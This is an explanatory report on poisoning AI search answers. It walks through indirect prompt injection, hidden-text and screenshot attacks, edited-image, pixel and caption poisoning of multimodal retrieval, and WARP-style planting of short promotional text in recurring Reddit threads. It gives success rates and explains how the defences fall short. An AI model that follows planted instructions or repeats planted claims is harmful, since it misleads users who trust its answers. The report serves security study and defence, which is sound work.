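# Can planted web text still poison AI search answers after fixes for image-based manipulation?

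## How AI systems answer from web pages and where planted text enters

In AI search, a language model reads web pages and writes an answer, usually with links to its sources. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries at the top of ordinary Google results), ChatGPT search and Perplexity. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for the question and gives them to the model to use in writing its answer. Deep-research agents extend this technique by running many searches for one question and returning a long report with citations.

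The documents come from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. Planted text is text that someone puts on a web page to change an AI system's answers. Developers have already fixed some similar tricks that use images. Whether planted text still works after such a fix depends on where the text enters the system and where the fix acts.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Google said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. AI Mode, a separate Google feature that gives longer answers, accounted for 6.8% of searches that October, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in Goodwin (2026), *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

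How often Google shows an AI overview depends heavily on the query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from fresh browsers in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, against 9.5% for the rest, so 13.7% is far too low an estimate for people who type full questions. The sample was also unusual because half of the queries concerned sport. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found Google overviews on about 97% of a different set of queries.

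The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight pages. YouTube received the most citations, at 5.5%, followed by English Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today. More than half of the cited hosts were cited only once in forty days. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so a page's absence from that first page is weak evidence that the overview does not use it.

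The most relevant figure for planted text is the share of citations that lead to user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages to which ordinary account holders can add text. UGC made up 14.2% of citations in Google's overviews, against 49.9% of the links on the first results page, so the overviews evidently favor other sources. The study excluded Wikipedia because its community enforces editorial rules, but anyone can edit most of it, and counting it would raise the share to nearly 19%. In shopping, cars and beauty, the share exceeded a quarter even without Wikipedia. Those samples are small (52 citations for beauty), but these are topics where people have something to sell and so a reason to plant text.

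### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Rules that the operator sets, and mostly keeps private, first determine whether the system searches the web. If it answers from memory instead, a planted page can't reach the answer through search.

If the system searches the web, a model first rewrites the user's question into search queries. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* explains that the rewriting may draw on the user's rough location or stored memories, such as that the user is vegan, and that the system may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. Google's guide for website owners calls its version "query fan-out", in which a question about a weedy lawn might become separate searches for herbicides and for weeding without chemicals. The operator controls this step, the user influences it slightly, and the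 publisher of a web page plays no part in it. Rewriting can produce searches that differ from what the user asked, but it also makes attacks harder because an attacker cannot know the queries in advance.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed 651 questions about American home internet through AI search engines' APIs, using the small models available there, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. ChatGPT wrote about four search queries per question, and the queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. It also added a brand that the user had not named to 28% of its queries. An attacker therefore does better with text that fits a whole topic than one phrasing.

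A search engine then matches the queries against its index. Its owner controls the index and the ranking, while publishers control only what their pages contain. Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible for a snippet, the short extract shown with each search result. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average, and 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. Planted text can enter at this step because a false page can still match a query closely. The event that matters is exposure, which occurs when the search retrieves the planted text and the system passes it to the answering model.

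The model may receive a page's full text or only a snippet, and planted text can make up a much larger share of a snippet. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open-source research agents that normally see only snippets of about 25 words from Reddit, because Reddit blocks their simple page requests. Thirteen planted words added to such a snippet make up about a third of it, while the planted text at the end of a full thread was at most 4% of the words. The search engine chooses the snippet, and a site's owner can restrict it with tags described in Google's *AI features and your website*, but a commenter can do neither. The snippet experiments assumed that the planted words would appear in the snippet, but on the live web a search engine may well pick a different sentence.

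The operator's software then narrows down the retrieved text. Many systems use a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved pages before the answering model receives them, and most limit the text's length. One of the three agents, Co-STORM, keeps 1,000 words per turn of its research. Another, OmniThink, cuts pages into pieces and keeps the three most similar to the section it is about to write. This step can remove a planted comment at the bottom of a long thread, but it can just as easily favor a planted passage that sticks closely to the topic, because similarity scores don't measure whether text is true.

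The model then chooses among the retrieved passages and writes an answer. In the textbook design described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each passage comes with its source, address and date, which give the model some grounds for preferring one to another. Order also matters. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. When Chen and Koudas shuffled identical sources, a source was cited in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. At equal rank, Reddit threads had less than a third of the odds of being cited that other pages had. But because the model has only text to go on, it may not be able to tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one.

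Citation is the last step, and it is an unreliable record of which pages shaped the answer. ChatGPT cited about three of its 26 pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) notes that citations need not list every page the system used, and *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats being selected as a source and influencing the wording as separate stages. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 327 of 3,481 overviews on medical questions cited no source. A planted claim can therefore shape an answer that doesn't link to the claim's page, and a planted page can be cited without its claim appearing. For this reason, measurements of planting separate the citation rate (the share of answers that cite a page carrying planted text) from the mention rate (the share that repeat the planted name or claim).

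### Instructions and false claims

Planted text works in two different ways. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a document instead of those from the person who asked. For example, an Austin food blogger might add a line telling any AI system that reads the page to answer in rhyme, and a user who asks for restaurants might then get the list in couplets. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes indirect prompt injection as malicious instructions placed in the data or tools that a model uses while it completes a query, and adds that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

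Content poisoning adds misleading text to a page without giving the model any instructions. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues added one sentence praising an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then recommended Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants and cited the thread. The model was working as its designers intended, by reading what people say about restaurants and reporting it.

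Google scanned public websites for planted instructions and found that some were meant for search optimisation, while others were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away or malicious attacks, SecurityWeek reports. A seller can order the model to praise a product or simply publish praise for it. The two tactics differ in how they work and have little difference in motive. A filter that looks for orders may catch the first tactic but can't catch the second, because plain praise contains no orders. Orders are also hard to detect, since many of the apparent injections in Google's scan were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

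In training-data poisoning, an attacker places text in the data a developer uses to train a model. This changes the model's weights, so it can affect answers even without a search, whereas planted web text affects an answer only if the search returns it. Some RAG research also assumes that an attacker can write directly to a system's document store, which requires much greater access than posting on a website.

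AI overviews also make mistakes without an attacker. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Mostly the pages did not mention the claim, but in 2.7% of all cases a cited page contradicted it. The true rate may be lower because the researchers could not read social media pages and some figures had changed by the time they checked. Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the overviews "can and will make mistakes". The well-known advice to put glue in pizza sauce came from an eleven-year-old Reddit joke, written before the overviews existed and so not meant to manipulate them. Because a wrong answer does not prove that someone planted text, researchers test for planting with invented names like Sol Azteca, which are very unlikely to appear in an answer by accident.

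### Carriers

Someone can plant the same instruction or claim in a web page in several ways. The simplest is to put it in visible text, such as a review or a forum comment. It can also be hidden text that is in the page's code but not visible on the reader's screen, such as white letters on a white background, an element positioned off the edge of the screen, or an HTML comment. Captions and metadata can hold it too, including the description attached to an image, the page title, and the structured data that tells search engines what a page is about. An image can also contain written words or a pattern of pixels that affects a model that processes images.

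Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on live websites are hidden from human readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 2,703 non-visible injections and 236 visible ones. Structured data carried about 26% of the injections in page bodies, and HTML comments carried nearly 5%. These counts cover only instructions. Someone planting a false claim has much less reason to hide it, since it looks like one more opinion to a human reader.

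Fixes usually target one way of delivering planted text. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) has two such defences. One strips out hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes, and the other removes invisible characters and standardises lookalike letters. The system deliberately lets visible text through, because that is what it exists to read. Likewise, a filter that examines an image's pixels doesn't check the caption, which reaches the model separately as text, or a forum comment, which involves no image. Even a perfect image fix could therefore leave the Sol Azteca sentence in place.

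Defenses against instructions in images and in text can overlap. If a developer trains a model to disregard instructions anywhere in a document, the training may help against both, but it does not directly protect against a false claim that contains no instruction.

### The stage formula

For an invented name, the chance that an answer repeats the planted text splits into two parts:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

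In a made-up example, 100 people ask about Mexican food in Austin. The planted sentence reaches the model in 60 of those runs, and the model repeats the name in 40% of the 60, or 24 answers. An image filter changes neither rate, so the count stays at 24. A better reranker that halves exposure lowers the count to 12, but an attacker can bring it back to 24 by planting the sentence on enough pages to restore exposure to 60%. If the model repeated lone recommendations only 10% of the time, the count would be 6 even with exposure at 60%.

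Experiments that paste planted text directly into the model's input measure only the second factor. In this example they would report 40%, which is correct for that factor but is not the rate users would encounter.

The formula leaves out mentions that occur without exposure. The full chance of a mention is P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure) + P(no exposure) × P(mention given no exposure), and the shorter formula holds only when the last factor is zero. Zhang and colleagues used invented names and saw no mentions without exposure, but famous names may be mentioned without it. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand absent from the question, no cited page named that brand. Some of those mentions may have come from pages that ChatGPT read but did not cite, but many seem to come from what it learned in training.

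Suppose the planted text promotes a real restaurant that the model would mention in 20% of answers anyway, and in 50% when it sees the planted text. If the model sees the text 60% of the time, the name appears in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% of answers. The attack has raised the rate by 18 percentage points, so reporting a 38% success rate would more than double its actual effect.

### The question, stated exactly

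This report covers consumer AI search and deep-research agents that read the live web. It excludes company chatbots that draw on a closed set of internal documents, because outsiders cannot add text to those documents.

The attacker has the powers of an ordinary web publisher. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The minimal attacker registers accounts by hand and posts through the normal forms, while the operational attacker buys tools for ageing accounts, coordinating posts and faking engagement. Such services are part of generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of getting AI systems to cite or repeat a client's content, and much of that business is legitimate. Both attackers can query the AI system like any other user and see which pages keep coming up, but they cannot change the search index, the reranker or the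 model's weights, or read the system's hidden prompts.

The main outcome is the mention rate, measured alongside the citation rate. When the attacker wants a more specific result, such as first place in a list of recommendations, the measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce that result.

A result reported "after the fix" means little unless the study names the fix, tests the system with it in place, and lets the attacker know about it. An attack redesigned with that knowledge is an adaptive attack, and the success rate that remains against it is the residual susceptibility. This report therefore asks in what share of answers a given system still repeats planted text after a particular fix for image-based manipulation, when the text comes from an ordinary publisher who knows about the fix and has changed tactics in response.

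## Manipulation through images and what fixes for it cover

The answer depends on which fix one has in mind, because image-based manipulation includes attacks that share little beyond the file type.

The most obvious method is to put readable words in a picture. A model that accepts images can read a screenshot of a sentence, but a filter that searches a page's text will miss it. OpenAI tested this method on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a public account of the model's risks and tests, describes how the company turned known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) into screenshots to see whether they still worked.

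The words can also be too faint for people to notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a 2025 post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. The researchers hid instructions in light blue text on a yellow background. Comet extracted the words and passed them to its model without separating them from the user's question, and the model treated them as commands. The attack works only if the user takes a screenshot of the attacker's page.

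Another method changes how a model encodes an image. To search a collection of images, software turns the question and each image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the images by how closely their embeddings match the question's. Small changes to an image's pixels can bring its embedding closer to the question's while the image looks much the same to a person.

Finally, an attacker can change what the picture shows. If someone asks how many toes a rooster has, a photo of a rooster with an extra toe is false evidence. The photo contains no words or instructions, so it is a form of content poisoning.

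### What developers fixed, and when

There was no single patch for these attacks. Developers announced separate measures for separate products, and most of those measures look for instructions.

The earliest fix on record dates from 25 September 2023. To stop users from getting round its rules by uploading a picture of a harmful request, OpenAI used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictured words into ordinary text, and then scored that text with its moderation tools. OpenAI reported that its refusal system, together with extra training, met its internal target of refusing 100% of a test set of screenshots. But a picture that recommends an invented restaurant contains nothing that a moderation tool would flag. OpenAI also warned against using GPT-4V to detect disinformation or verify facts.

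In October 2024, Anthropic released a mode in which its Claude models operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and warned that the screenshots might contain injected instructions. By September 2025, it had added classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, to flag suspicious screenshots. When a screenshot was flagged, Claude would ask the user to confirm before taking its next action. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude instead checks whether the instruction came from the user. Both versions warn that instructions in images may still override the user's.

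Chaikin and Sahib reported the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Their timeline lists no fix, though Perplexity may have made one later.

Anthropic made the clearest announcement of a fix for images on web pages in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote that the classifiers in its Chrome extension scan all untrusted content for commands, including commands in hidden text and "manipulated images". It tested the extension against an adaptive automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. These results combine images with other kinds of content, so they don't show how well the image detection works.

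Later system cards have the same gap. In June 2026, Anthropic divided its injection tests for Claude Sonnet 5 into coding, computer use and browser use. The computer-use tests are probably the closest to an image test, since the model works from screenshots, but screenshots contain mostly ordinary page text. Opus 5 did better still the next month. According to The Decoder, attacks on it failed in all 129 browser scenarios with a setting called Auto Mode on. The Decoder also reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

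OpenAI's recent reports are no more specific about images. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections for vision and prompt injection. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version of the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as possible carriers. Several of these can contain pictures, but the averages don't measure pictures separately.

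Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. In a test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which VentureBeat reported, a single attack got through 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better, but someone who plants text on the web can still try many times.

So "after the image fix" could refer to OpenAI's text recognition in 2023, Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 or something a company never announced.

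### An edited picture as evidence

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which the false information is in the image itself. The attacker adds one edited image per question to a collection that a RAG system searches. The attacker can't write the caption or any other text, and knows nothing about the system's internal workings.

The attacker takes a genuine picture that suits the question and uses an image-editing model to change only the detail that determines the answer. This works because models attend to different parts of a picture when captioning it than when answering a question about it. A model's caption for a picture of a rooster describes the bird but not its toes, so the caption stays accurate after the toes are altered and the picture remains easy to find. When a user then asks about the toes, the model attends to the altered part.

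The researchers tested 1,260 edited images on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, the models answered 49.3% of the questions correctly without a picture and 83.6% with the genuine one. Their reliance on pictures is therefore useful most of the time, and a developer could not simply remove it. With the edited picture, the models gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time, and they did so in 62.4% of cases even where they had answered correctly without a picture.

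Changes of color worked best, at 86.9%, and changes to the layout of a scene worked worst, at 53.9%.

These figures apply only when the system has already found the edited image. In collections of 30,000 pictures, the complete attack succeeded between 40.16% and 65.40% of the time, depending on the models and the collection. The complete success rate is roughly the product of the rates for the two stages, as the stage formula predicts. With the captioning model least favorable to the attacker, the search found the edited image 57.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 gave the false answer 70.1% of the time once it had the image. The product is 40.1%, close to the lowest complete rate measured for GPT-5.4 in that setting, 40.95%.

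The live web would probably be harder for the attacker than the test was. The test collections came from COCO and Flickr30k, which are mostly everyday photos, so few images closely resembled a picture of a particular bird. A web search would return many genuine photos of the same bird. When GPT-5.4 wrote the captions, the retrieval rate fell from 89.1% with 1,000 COCO images to 72.0% with 30,000. The answering model also saw only the picture, whereas an AI search system would usually have text from several pages. The rates also exclude failed edits, which were about a quarter of the attempts.

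### Winning the search with pixels or a caption

Many systems store each image with a caption and use both in the ranking. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write the score as

score = α × similarity(question, image) + (1 − α) × similarity(question, caption)

where α is the weight of the image, between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are equal and a genuine record has similarities of 0.5 for its image and 0.7 for its caption, which gives a score of 0.6. An attacker's record starts at 0.3 and 0.5 and so scores 0.4. If the attacker alters the pixels until the image similarity is 0.8, the record scores 0.65 and wins with its caption unchanged. If the attacker instead rewrites the caption until its similarity is 0.95, the record scores 0.625 and wins with its image unchanged. (The numbers are made up.)

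Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, altered the pixels of pictures unrelated to the question so that a retriever would rank them highly. The system then wrote its own captions for the pictures, which pushed useful evidence out of the three records that the answering model received. In one example, a model identified a plant as *Vitis labrusca*, the fox grape, when it had the proper evidence, but answered "Unknown" after the attack. The attacker can spoil an answer this way but doesn't choose what replaces it, so the method would be of little use to a restaurant that wants to be recommended.

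The researchers used a collection of 481,782 records and added three altered images for each of 1,000 questions. The attack succeeded 77.6% of the time on average, counting only questions that a model got wrong without retrieval and right with clean retrieval. Across all questions, accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with clean retrieval and about 17% after the attack, which erased the gain from retrieval. When the attacker made images for a whole category of questions instead of a single question, the success rate was 51.6%.

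FAIRP requires an attacker to know the internals of the retriever's image encoder and of the model that writes the captions, which an ordinary publisher does not. Images made for one retriever reached the top three results of another only 3% of the time. A search company that uses a public encoder would be more exposed, because an attacker could download a copy. Rewriting the question offers limited protection. When the system searched with four phrasings of each question, as AI search often does, the attack's average success rate was still 60.1%.

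Edemacu and Shokri's attack, MEPA, adds one false caption per question without changing the image. They had a language model write candidate captions, discarded those that fitted the image too poorly and kept the one that best matched the question. They tested MEPA on 230 questions from the MMQA dataset and 2,511 from the WebQA dataset.

The study's best-known figures, over 35% on MMQA and as high as 90% on WebQA, are retrieval rates. They measure how often the planted caption was among the results the system passed on (the top result for MMQA and the top two for WebQA). Across four retrievers, the rate ranged from 38.3% to 86.5% on MMQA and from 11.4% to 94.1% on WebQA. The 11.4% rate came from SigLIP, which found the genuine evidence for only 15.7% of WebQA questions even before the attack, so its low rate was mostly due to poor retrieval.

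The attack success rates in the same study, which reach 91.6% on MMQA and 66.7% on WebQA, need more caution. Edemacu and Shokri counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared word for word in the planted caption. An answer that is a common word can meet that test by accident. This may explain why the success rate on WebQA was about 25% with SigLIP, even though SigLIP retrieved the planted caption for only 11.4% of the questions. The researchers did not report how often answers matched the captions without an attack, so readers can't subtract the accidental matches.

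The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence. With OpenCLIP as the retriever and LLaVA as the answering model, accuracy on WebQA dropped from 39.4% to 6.3%. Both answering models in the study are old, and newer ones might be better at spotting a false caption. But the retriever selects material before the answering model receives it, so a better answering model alone would not stop the caption from being retrieved.

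### What each fix closes

Extracting and screening the words in an image blocks the attack OpenAI had in mind in 2023, a forbidden request written in a picture. It can also catch planted instructions if the screening looks for them and the OCR software reads faint words as well as the model does. It cannot detect manipulation in a picture without words, and it may miss false text that looks ordinary. Some of the Vis-Poison edits changed signs within the scene, and models shown these edits gave the attacker's answer 78.6% of the time. OCR would read such a sign correctly, and a moderation tool would not flag it.

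Liang and colleagues tried a stronger version of text screening. They had GPT-5.4 describe each edited picture, then ran the description through a jailbreak detector and a fact-checker that searched the web. This blocked 22.78% of the pictures, compared with every sample of an older attack that relied on planted instructions.

Treating images as untrusted is a broader fix. Chaikin and Sahib trace the browser attacks to a failure to separate the user's input from web content. A model that keeps them separate can ignore instructions in an image, however visible the text is. Anthropic's training and classifiers work on this principle. But a system that ignores instructions in an image will still take information from it, such as the number of toes on a rooster in a photo.

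One fix for attacks that depend on exact pixel values is to alter the image before the model reads it, for example by shrinking, compressing or blurring it. This might disrupt FAIRP, although an attacker who knew about the step could design images to survive it. It might also remove some faint words. Readable words and an extra toe would usually remain, since processing that destroyed them would also make genuine pictures useless.

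A system can also give images less weight in its ranking by lowering α. Ju and colleagues found that this weakened their attack but made the retriever miss more genuine evidence. The change also gives captions more weight, which helps an attacker who plants them.

MEPA cannot work if the system writes every caption itself. Ju and colleagues adapted older attacks that pair an image with malicious text for use against such a system, and the success rate was only 2.3%. But Vis-Poison and FAIRP both succeeded against systems that wrote their own captions. These systems also lose details that a publisher's caption can add, such as a person's name or the date of an event.

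Checks for tampering have done poorly so far. A forgery detector flagged 3.89% of the Vis-Poison images at its default setting. Edemacu and Shokri found that planted captions fitted their images about as well as genuine ones did, as expected, since they had selected the planted captions partly for fit. Showing the model three retrieved images instead of one lowered Vis-Poison's success from 70.6% to 63.1%. That test probably understates the value of comparison, because the extra images came from a general photo collection and few would have contradicted the edited one.

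### From fixed images to safe answers

Someone who reasons that images are fixed, so answers are safe, is relying on several assumptions.

An AI search product may not have a fix for image-based manipulation. OpenAI announced its measure for images that users upload, and Anthropic announced its measures for agents that operate a browser or a computer. Neither announcement shows that a given AI search product screens the images it retrieves.

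Another assumption is that the fix holds up against people who know about it. This is fairly safe to assume for instructions, and is getting safer. Anthropic's 1.4% figure comes from a test that gave the attacker many attempts, and its 2026 models did better than their predecessors in similar tests.

The argument also wrongly assumes that the fix covers every way an image can mislead. An edited photo gives no instructions, and the checks that Liang and colleagues tried missed most of their edited photos. It is less clear how much this matters for AI search today, because nobody has shown the attack working on a live search product and many answers probably depend on text alone.

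The weakest assumption is that an attacker needs images to change the answer. MEPA changed answers without altering any pixels. Chaikin and Sahib also tested the browser Fellou, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but followed instructions in a page's visible text, even when the user had only asked it to open the page. Training a model to ignore commands from any source would help against those instructions, but not against the Sol Azteca comment. That comment also takes less work to produce than an edited photo.

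## Adding text to pages that research agents already read

The invented restaurant Sol Azteca comes from an attack that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech call WARP, short for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. The attacker adds a sentence or a paragraph to a page that already ranks well and is open to the public, such as a popular Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article. This avoids having to build a website and wait for it to climb the search rankings.

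### Many questions, few pages

An attacker can't predict how users will word their questions or which searches an agent will run, so WARP relies on the fact that different searches on a topic often return the same pages.

To check this, count the questions on a topic for which an agent retrieves a given page. That count is the page's recurrence score:

recurrence score of page u = number of questions in the topic for which the agent retrieves u

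Suppose eleven people ask about Mexican food in Austin, each in different words, and the agent retrieves the same Reddit thread for nine of them. The thread has a score of 9, and one comment on it could reach those nine answers. Zhang and colleagues set a low bar for calling a page recurring, requiring a score of only 2 or more.

The researchers measured recurrence with 176 questions on 11 topics. They started each topic with one to three search phrases, such as "best brunch spots in Detroit" or "how to cancel Comcast Xfinity", and GPT-5.1 wrote ten rewordings of each phrase. They favored topics on which people want advice or opinions, because those searches tend to return discussion threads. They ran the questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three got Google results through the same commercial service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI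 model from 2024.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content (UGC), and more than half of those were on Reddit. STORM retrieved 163 recurring UGC pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM retrieved at least one for each of the eleven topics, and the other two each did so for ten topics. The highest score for any page was 16. Questions about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, produced the most recurring pages, partly because that topic had 33 questions and most of the others had 11. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one.

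The premise holds up, but the way the researchers built the topics favored it. Eleven rewordings of one question should lead to more of the same pages than eleven questions from people who share an interest. The overlap between agents was also modest. STORM and Co-STORM, which share much of their code, had 37 recurring pages in common out of 181, and STORM and OmniThink had 23 out of 184. An agent using a different search engine might overlap with them even less. Few of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved in Chen and Koudas's replay ranked highly on Google, so an attacker who picks a thread by searching Google may pick one that ChatGPT never reads.

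### Testing the attack without posting anything

Zhang and colleagues thought it would be unethical to post false recommendations on real websites, so they built GeoStorm, a simulation framework that sits between the search engine and the agent. The agent searches the live web. If the results include a page the researchers have targeted, GeoStorm adds the planted text to that page's content before the agent receives it. If the search doesn't return the page, GeoStorm adds nothing, so the simulated attacker can't force the agent to read anything.

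For each topic, GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph promoting something that doesn't exist, such as a dating app called SilverPath or a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. The model then reworked the paragraph to suit the topic's questions, with access to 80% of them, and cut it to about 13 words. A real attacker would have to guess the questions, although 13 words leave little room to tailor a text to many of them.

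In the main test, the researchers added the 13 words to the end of the page's search snippet. In the simplest version, they did this for one page per topic, the UGC page with the highest recurrence score. They also tried it with the top three pages, and then with every retrieved page from the same community, such as a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums).

An attacker could also use a simulation like this to rehearse cheaply. In an interview for Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, Triedman put the cost at about two cents per run.

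### Results with about 13 words

| Agent | Pages with planted text | Exposure | Citation rate | Mention given exposure | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole community | 66.7% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
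| STORM | Whole community | 90.3% | 72.9% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole community | 86.4% | 39.9% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

When one page contained the planted text, the text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. In those runs, the report repeated the invented name 38–51% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a mention rate of 22–37% across all reports, which fits the 20–40% success rate that Triedman reported to Indicator.

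The paper's abstract says 38–51% of reports cite the planted text, but in the results table those figures are the mention rates among exposed runs. Across all reports, 34–61% cited the page. The abstract also says that an attack on an entire subreddit had citation rates of 30–53%. Those figures match the mention rates among exposed runs in another test, which planted longer text on three full pages.

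Adding text to three pages instead of one raised the mention rate for all three agents. Adding it to a whole community instead of three pages raised the rate further only for STORM. With OmniThink, exposure rose but the mention rate fell from 32.8% to 20.0%. The community attack may have reached OmniThink through threads that fitted the question less well, because it stays on one site, while the three most frequently retrieved pages can be on different sites.

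The agents usually reworded what they found. One planted sentence was about many customers using a service called CancelEase to cancel Xfinity. STORM wrote in its report that some customers had turned to services like CancelEase, and linked to the Reddit thread. Someone reading the thread might have recognised an advertisement, but the report had the same neutral tone throughout, so its reader had fewer clues.

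### Why the agents differ

In Co-STORM, several AI "experts" hold a conversation, searching the web and citing what they find. The system stores whatever they cite in a knowledge base and uses it to write a report. Snippets easily fit within Co-STORM's word limit, and in every exposed run it cited the page with the planted text, filtering nothing out at this stage. About half of its reports still left out the invented name, because the model did not use everything in the knowledge base.

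STORM researches each question from three perspectives, with three rounds of searches for each. It retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 5.9 for OmniThink. STORM probably had the highest exposure because more searches gave it more chances to find the planted page. The same page can also appear in several rounds, so thorough research can make this attack easier.

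OmniThink is the most selective agent. It keeps only the text most similar to each section of its report, so even a short snippet may be left out. This lowered the mention rate, but not enough to make the agent safe, since planted recommendations are usually on topic. Triedman also said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a short text closely resembling the question can be particularly convincing to a language model.

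### Full pages and longer text

Commercial agents with their own web crawlers may read whole threads, where much more genuine text surrounds a planted comment. To approximate this, Zhang and colleagues took full Reddit threads, with a median length of about 1,000 words, from an archive. For each topic, they added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads.

Exposed reports still mentioned the invented name 52.5% of the time with Co-STORM, 40.6% with STORM and 29.7% with OmniThink. These rates are 9 to 12 percentage points lower than the three-page snippet results, which are the better comparison because the full-page test also used three pages. The researchers instead compare them with the one-page snippet results and find only modest declines.

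The overall mention rate fell further, from 40.9% to 18.8% with Co-STORM, from 45.8% to 30.7% with STORM and from 32.8% to 18.3% with OmniThink. Co-STORM had the largest drop because its exposure fell from 66.1% to 35.7%. Its word limit probably caused this by cutting off the ends of long threads. Reading full pages therefore gives some protection, but it would give less against a comment near the top of a thread, since the researchers placed theirs at the end, the least favorable position for an attacker.

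They also varied the length of the planted text in the Xfinity topic, this time in snippets. With about 8 words, exposed Co-STORM reports mentioned CancelEase 15.4% of the time. The rate was 72.2% with 13 words and 100% with 21. STORM's rate rose from 42.9% to 66.7% and then 88.9% at the same lengths. Beyond 21 words, longer text made no consistent difference. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, but its percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests that each is based on only about eight runs.

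Mention rates varied a good deal even when the added text was the same length. With about 13 words, exposed Co-STORM reports on Xfinity mentioned CancelEase 41.2% of the time in the main test and 72.2% in the length test. STORM's rates were 43.5% and 66.7%. Either small changes in wording matter a lot or chance does, so small differences between agents shouldn't carry much weight.

### Why some topics resist

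The results for single topics vary even more. Eight out of nine exposed Co-STORM reports named the invented brunch spot in Detroit. When asked whether a Roomba i3 or a Dyson V15 is the better vacuum cleaner, only one exposed report in seven mentioned the invented product. STORM never mentioned BananaCoin, even in reports that cited the page promoting it.

The attack can fail at either stage. For weight-loss supplements, none of the agents received the planted text. Their searches mostly returned pages that outsiders can't edit, perhaps from health authorities, so the attacker had no good thread to use. For vacuum cleaners and cryptocurrency, the attack failed at the later stage. A question that compares two named products gives the model little reason to name a third. In cryptocurrency, the model probably already knows the leading names and has less need for a new one. Local restaurants are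 at the other extreme, since visitors expect unfamiliar names and the model has little reason to doubt them.

The topics without exposure may also affect the overall rates. No whole number of questions out of 176 comes to 60.6%, so the percentages in the table seem to be averages over topics or shares of a smaller set. The rates for all 176 questions could be lower.

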